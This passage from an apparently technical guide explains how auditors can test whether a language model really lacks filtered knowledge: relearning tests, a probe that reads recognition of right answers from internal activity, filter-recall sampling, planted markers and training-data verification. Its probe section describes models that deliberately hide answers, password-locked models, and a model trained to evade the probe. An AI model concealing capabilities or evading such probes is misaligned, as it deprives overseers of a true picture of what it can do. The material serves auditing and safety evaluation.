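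The shape of the relearning curve may be more informative than the total. In one version of their method, Glarou and Jaggi had the ordinary and reversed steps share the running averages that a training program uses to adjust its updates. This made the loss on medical text much higher at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning. A steep early drop can therefore indicate shallow suppression. It can also occur in a properly filtered model as it corrects the probabilities of specialist words, so the auditor should first apply Shilov and colleagues' calibration step and then check how quickly the remaining loss falls.

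### Reading recognition from internal activity

The tests above all involve further training. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instead looks for signs in a model's internal activity that the model recognises the right answer. The idea comes from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among several false ones and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

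As a language model reads a question and its answer options, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Dingeto's probe uses the list at the last token of each option, in one layer near the middle of the model. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. For each question, the auditor subtracts the average list for the wrong options from the list for the right option.
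3. The average of these differences over all the questions is the recognition direction, w.
4. For a new question, the auditor multiplies each option's list by w, number by number, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total is the one the model appears to recognise.

In symbols, if x(q, j) is the list for option j of question q, c is the right option, and k is the number of options,

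w = average over q of [ x(q, c) − (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ x(q, j) over the wrong options j ],

and the score of an option is r(j) = w · x(q, j).

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The probe still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also worked on models that other researchers had built to hide knowledge, scoring 93% on one that answers properly only when given a password and 90% on one that had undergone circuit breaking.

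None of these experiments used a filtered model, so the method is untested on filtered models. But it should be easy to adapt, because the questions in step 1 don't have to come from the target domain. A direction that Dingeto fitted to MMLU, the general knowledge test, picked the right answer to WMDP questions 80% of the time. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction. The lock-picking auditor could fit the probe to questions about plumbing and apply it to locks, using a single GPU and no further training.

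If Model F knows nothing about locks, the probe should do about as well on real locks as on the invented one. Suppose the probe picks the right option for 33% of the invented-lock questions and about 80% of questions whose answers Model F knows but hides. With 200 questions, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.3 points. Model F would have to be hiding the answers to about 35 of the questions to produce that difference, so the probe could easily miss a smaller amount of knowledge.

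Dingeto also describes a detector that flags individual questions on which a model is hiding something. It calculates

D = (highest recognition score among the options) − (recognition score of the option the model chose).

A large D means the model appears to recognise one answer but gave another. This part does need an earlier checkpoint, because Dingeto fits the recognition direction to a copy of the model from before it learned to hide answers. For a filtered model, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining might work if any concealment came from later training, but not if the developer suppressed the subject during pretraining. The detector is also less accurate than the probe's main results suggest. When Dingeto trained a model to hide its answers, the detector scored a hidden answer higher than an unknown one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

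The probe has two more serious weaknesses. One is that it can miss knowledge that is still recoverable. After Dingeto applied RMU to a model, the probe's accuracy on the removed subject fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Yet Shilov and colleagues' model, unlearned with the same method, regained its biology knowledge after only 50 steps of training. Dingeto accepts that light training can bring some of the knowledge back. A low probe score therefore shows that the model doesn't currently recognise the answers, not that it never learned them.

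The other weakness is that a developer can train a model to evade the probe. Dingeto trained one that answered 71% of questions correctly when given a trigger. Without the trigger, the probe picked the right option 34% of the time, about the same as for unknown questions. More complicated probes did no better. So an auditor who suspects deliberate deception shouldn't rely on this test.

### Checking that each test can find knowledge

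In all four tests, finding no effect is evidence that the model is ignorant, but a broken test can produce the same result. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a different kind of audit, which checked for a software fault that lets a language model use words it hasn't reached yet. Three models appeared to be free of the fault, but the test also missed all 24 faults that the researchers then planted in each one. The models had loaded incorrectly and were producing the same output whatever the input. The researchers now accept a clean result only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model.

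The recognition probe had a similar problem on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The first version picked the right answer only 39% of the time, because a few very large numbers in the model's activity outweighed the rest. After Dingeto rescaled them, accuracy rose to 74%. An auditor using the first version might have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't learned certain things.

Each test should therefore first find knowledge the auditor is sure the model has. Suppose Model F scores 75% on questions about bicycle repair. The auditor can make several copies of the model and hide this knowledge differently in each, for example with RMU, with circuit breaking, or by training the copy to give wrong answers. The auditor then runs all four tests on every copy. If a test misses the bicycle repair knowledge in one of the copies, a clean result from that test on locks can't rule out that kind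 of hiding. Based on the published results, the probe will probably miss the knowledge in the RMU copy, while the relearning test should find it.

The bicycle questions should include some that Model F knows only slightly, because a test that detects thorough knowledge may still miss slight knowledge. A method like DETER works throughout pretraining, so the auditor would need another pretraining run to reproduce it at full size. Checking the developer's training code and logs is a more practical way to find out whether the company used it.

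## What the training data and planted markers can show

The tests so far all examine the model. A developer who says a model never learned about locks is also making a claim about its training data, and an auditor can check that claim by inspecting the filter, the data and the records of the training run. This wouldn't help with an unlearned model, which did train on the subject. With a filtered model, the auditor can estimate how many documents about the subject the filter missed, and try to confirm that the developer trained on the documents that remained.

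### Estimating what the filter missed

A filter's recall is the share of documents about the target domain that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that really are about the target domain. If a collection has N documents, a share p of them is about the target domain, and the filter's recall is r, then the number of documents it misses is

N × p × (1 − r).

O'Brien and colleagues measured their word list on two test sets. It had 98.0% recall and 58% precision on one, and 98.2% recall and 44% precision on the other. Their first training stage used about 410 million documents. If 1% of these were about the target domain, a word list with that recall would have missed 73,000 to 81,000 of them. The 1% is a guess, but it is plausible because the word list and their classifier together removed 0.94% of documents when the classifier was set to remove only those it scored above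 0.5.

The missed documents would contain 90 to 100 million tokens, at an average of about 1,200 tokens each. The filtered models hadn't caught up with the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of further training on biology papers. So this much text would probably teach a model something about the subject but leave it well behind a control.

The precision figures don't apply to the real training data, because more than a third of the documents in each test set were about the target domain. The word list removed 8.42% of the real documents. If only 1% of the real documents were about that domain, then about 12% of the removed documents were about it.

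### Why the measured recall may be too high

The 98% comes mostly from scientific papers. Of the 10,809 target documents in the larger test set, 2,444 were papers and 7,338 were papers that an AI model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The word list came from other papers in the same collection, so it was likely to match the technical terms in the test documents.

The remaining 1,027 were ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues chose them from pages that the word list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch them all. This explains the whole difference in recall between the two test sets. If the list catches 98.02% of the 9,782 papers and rewritten papers, plus all 1,027 web pages, its recall on the larger set is 98.21%, which matches the reported figure. Neither test set shows how often the list misses an ordinary web page.

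Recall is probably lower on text that doesn't read like a paper. A forum post may describe a technique in slang, a program may contain only abbreviations, and a Spanish translation may contain none of the English terms. Translations were a minor problem for O'Brien and colleagues, who used English web text, but they would be a serious one for a developer with data in many languages.

### Sampling the documents that remain

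The auditor can read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept instead of relying on test sets. If none of n documents is about the target domain, the 95% upper limit on the domain's true share is about 3/n. The word list kept about 375 million documents in the first stage. To show that no more than 80,000 of them were about the target domain, the auditor would have to read about 14,000 without finding one. An AI model can do most of this reading if experts check some of its labels.

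It helps to sample more heavily where the filter is likely to fail. Suppose the lock-picking company's filter removes documents with two or more listed terms, and 60,000 of the 9.96 million documents it kept contain exactly one. The auditor reads 1,000 of these and finds 50 about locks, which suggests about 3,000 in the whole group. The auditor also reads 5,000 of the other 9.9 million and finds none about locks, so that group could contain up to 5,900 such documents. If all 40,000 removed documents were about locks, the filter's recall is between 82% and 93%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, so the auditor should divide it by language and source, and read more from the parts where the filter seems likely to miss documents.

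Another option is to run a second search that works differently, for example by comparing the meaning of documents instead of matching words. If this search finds 500 documents about locks in the original collection, and the filter removed 450 of them, the filter's recall is about 90%. This estimate is too high if both methods tend to miss the same documents.

### What the missed documents teach

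Recall measures the share of target documents that a filter removes, but a model may learn a lot from a few that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested an extreme case with 400-million-parameter models, labelling only half of the training data by subject. Their filter removed the labelled documents on four specialist subjects and treated everything unlabelled as general text, so its recall was 50%. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on these subjects, meaning they did as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. They learned most of what they would have learned from the full set, even though they saw only the general text and half of the specialist documents.

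With the same labels, the modular method, which stores each subject in a removable part, reached a ratio of 0.60 once the researchers switched those parts off. Every part of the model trained on the unlabelled documents. Roland and colleagues suspect that parts already specialised in a subject stored most of what the model learned about it from these documents. However, the modular method had a slightly lower ratio on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

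A filter with 98% recall lets through 2% of the documents it should remove, far less than half. But Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, so the documents their filter missed were much like the ones it caught. A real filter misses particular kinds of document, which might be popular articles with little useful detail or a forum where practitioners explain what the papers leave out. The auditor should therefore read the missed documents as well as count them.

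### Why ordinary membership tests don't settle the question

An auditor who can't see the training data might try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a particular document. The most common sign is an unusually low loss on that document.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests lack a valid comparison. To know whether a model's loss on a document is unusually low, the auditor has to know what the loss would have been if the developer had left the document out. That requires another model, trained without the document, which nobody has. Auditors trying to show the opposite, that a model never learned something, also lack a control model.

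Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring the loss on documents that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data ends. But a model may predict newer articles less well simply because they cover different events. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the auditor learns nothing from them about older material. An author could also compare the model's loss on a published text with its loss on unpublished drafts, but the model may have trained on other people's quotations from the published version.

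Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently mistake samples that resemble the training data for training data. This is a particular problem for filtered models, because the retained data often contains documents similar to the withheld ones. An auditor could wrongly accuse a developer of training on a withheld virology paper when the model was only trained on a similar one.

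Even word-for-word recitation doesn't prove that a model was trained on that exact text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment, and their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, although its training data did not contain them in that form.

### How planted markers replace the control model

A planted marker avoids the problem because the auditor creates the comparison before training starts. It works as follows:

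1. The auditor generates 100 pairs of random strings, all of the same length and type.
2. For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin to choose one string, which goes into documents that are due for removal. The auditor keeps the other string secret.
3. The developer filters the data and trains the model.
4. The auditor measures the model's loss on both strings in each pair and counts how often the planted one has the lower loss.

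If the model never trained on the marked documents, the planted string in each pair has an even chance of having a lower loss than the secret one. That should happen in about 50 of the 100 pairs, and the probability of it happening in 59 or more is less than 5%. The auditor needs no control model, because the loss on the secret strings shows what the loss on the planted ones would have been without training.

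Zhang, Das and colleagues describe a version that can test a single string. The auditor picks the string at random from a large set X and later ranks every string in X by the model's loss. For any given model, only k strings can be among the k lowest. If the model never trained on the planted string, the chance that it is one of them is therefore at most

k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of strings in the set. A planted string with the lowest loss out of 10,000 would be a one-in-10,000 coincidence. This holds only if the auditor really chose at random and the string didn't affect other training data, which is why it should be meaningless text that nobody would quote.

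What the test shows depends on how the auditor chose the documents. If the auditor marks documents that the filter has already flagged, the test shows whether the developer left them out. To test the filter's recall as well, the auditor has to find documents about the target domain without using the filter, and mark them before it runs. The result then applies only to documents of that kind, so markers in scientific papers can't show how the filter handles forum posts. An auditor who has the filtered data, and trusts that it is the data the developer used, can search it for the marked documents, so testing the model is most useful when that trust is missing.

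The auditor may not need the developer's help to plant markers. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes markers designed for copyright holders to add to documents before publication. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that human readers wouldn't notice. A journal that publishes virology papers could add markers to them for an auditor. The developer would then find it harder to remove only the marked documents.

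### How often a model has to see a marker

A clean result means little if the model wouldn't have remembered the marker anyway. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured how many copies of a text a model must see to remember it. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, invented biographies and test questions added. They chose at random whether each candidate text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

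The table uses their results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The middle column shows how often a text they added had a lower loss than one they left out. The last column gives the resulting chance that a test with 100 pairs would reach 59 if every marker got into the training data.

| Copies of each text | Added text has the lower loss | Chance of detection with 100 pairs |
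|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% to 54% | 13% to 18% |
| 4 | 56% to 65% | 28% to 92% |
| 16 | 73% to 90% | Over 99% |
| 64 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With one copy of each marker, the auditor would need 1,000 to 1,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detection. Random strings may be easier to detect than these texts, since strings of the same type and length differ less in how hard they are to predict. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that models memorised sequences of rare tokens most easily, then model-generated text, and then random tokens.

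The number of copies needed to detect a marker falls with model size and rises with the size of the training set. Wei, Wang and Jia looked for random-looking strings that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

Markers are therefore good at detecting that a developer never switched on a filter, but poor at finding small leaks. Suppose the lock-picking company's filter misses 2% of the marked documents. If each of the 100 strings is in its own document, about two get through. Even if the model memorised both perfectly, the planted strings would win only 51 times out of 100 on average, and the auditor would need about 15,500 pairs to distinguish this rate reliably from chance.

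Putting the same string in many documents and using the ranking test is better. For 90 copies to get past a filter that misses 2%, the company would need to put the string in 4,500 documents, so its 40,000 documents are enough for eight such strings. However, software that removes duplicates or gibberish might delete the strings but leave the documents, and the result would then look clean even though the filter had failed.

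The auditor can check for this by planting other markers in harmless documents that the filter will keep, using as many copies as are expected to leak through the filter. If the test doesn't detect those markers, it couldn't have detected the others.

When Wei, Godbole and colleagues added texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised them. If a developer switched the filter on late, the final model might show no trace of the markers that got through earlier, so the auditor should also test early checkpoints.

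Markers don't seem to harm the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data, with little effect on overall performance. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting markers in the run that produces the final model, so that no separate model has to be trained for the audit. When one run contains several markers, each should have little effect on the model's loss on the others. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) includes this condition in its method for choosing markers. Wei, Wang and Jia found that random character strings met the condition, while markers made by swapping letters for lookalikes weakened one another.

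### Checking that the developer used the disclosed data

A developer could show the auditor a clean collection and train on a different one. Markers in the retained documents can show that the developer used those documents, but they can't rule out that it also used others.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the saved checkpoints. The auditor then combines three methods:

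- The developer has to derive the random seed from a hash of the data, a short code that changes if any document changes. Any change to the data would therefore change the order of training, so the developer can't easily invent a different data set afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
- A model has an unusually low loss on text it has just trained on. The auditor samples 1% of the data and checks that each checkpoint shows this effect for the documents that supposedly came just before it.
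- The auditor repeats the training between some pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's. They won't match exactly, because of small differences in how the hardware calculates, but they should be close.

The seed and sampling checks use about 1.3% of the training compute, or $2.6 million for a $200 million run. Repeating parts of the training costs extra and requires similar hardware.

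For a filtered model, the most worrying deception is secretly adding a small amount of text, which is also what the checks are worst at detecting. The sampling check can't find undisclosed documents because the auditor doesn't have them, but repeating the training can reveal them. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, Choi and colleagues could detect an extra 5% of text from a different source in one stretch between checkpoints. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of text added in only a few stretches.

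Suppose the lock-picking company secretly trains on its 40,000 withheld documents. If it spreads them evenly, they add only 0.4% to each stretch of training, much less than the amounts in these experiments. If it puts them all in 5 of the 100 stretches, they add 8% to each of those, but the auditor has to choose the right stretches to repeat. Repeating ten at random would cost $20 million and have only a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. An unusually large change in the parameters between two checkpoints might show the auditor where to look, although the company could hide it by dropping an equal amount of disclosed text.

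The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes similar checks for a public collection of training data, notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal checkpoints and training records for commercial reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secure computer that both sides trust.

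### When the data is absent but the knowledge isn't

Even if the auditor could prove that the model never trained on the withheld documents, the model might still have learned their contents from other sources. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The model would still learn about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites, so a chatbot's ability to summarise a book doesn't prove that it was trained on the book.

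Synthetic data can contain the same facts as the withheld documents without any of their markers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of invented biographies, and the models could still answer questions about the people in them. The auditor should therefore ask which models wrote the synthetic data and what those models had trained on.

A model can also infer missing information from related text, as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models trained on filtered data did with viral mutations. Even a filter with perfect recall would not prevent this.

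Finally, a user or a search tool can supply the missing information after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it was included in the prompt. If the lock-picking company releases Model F with a search tool, the auditor should run the test with and without the tool.
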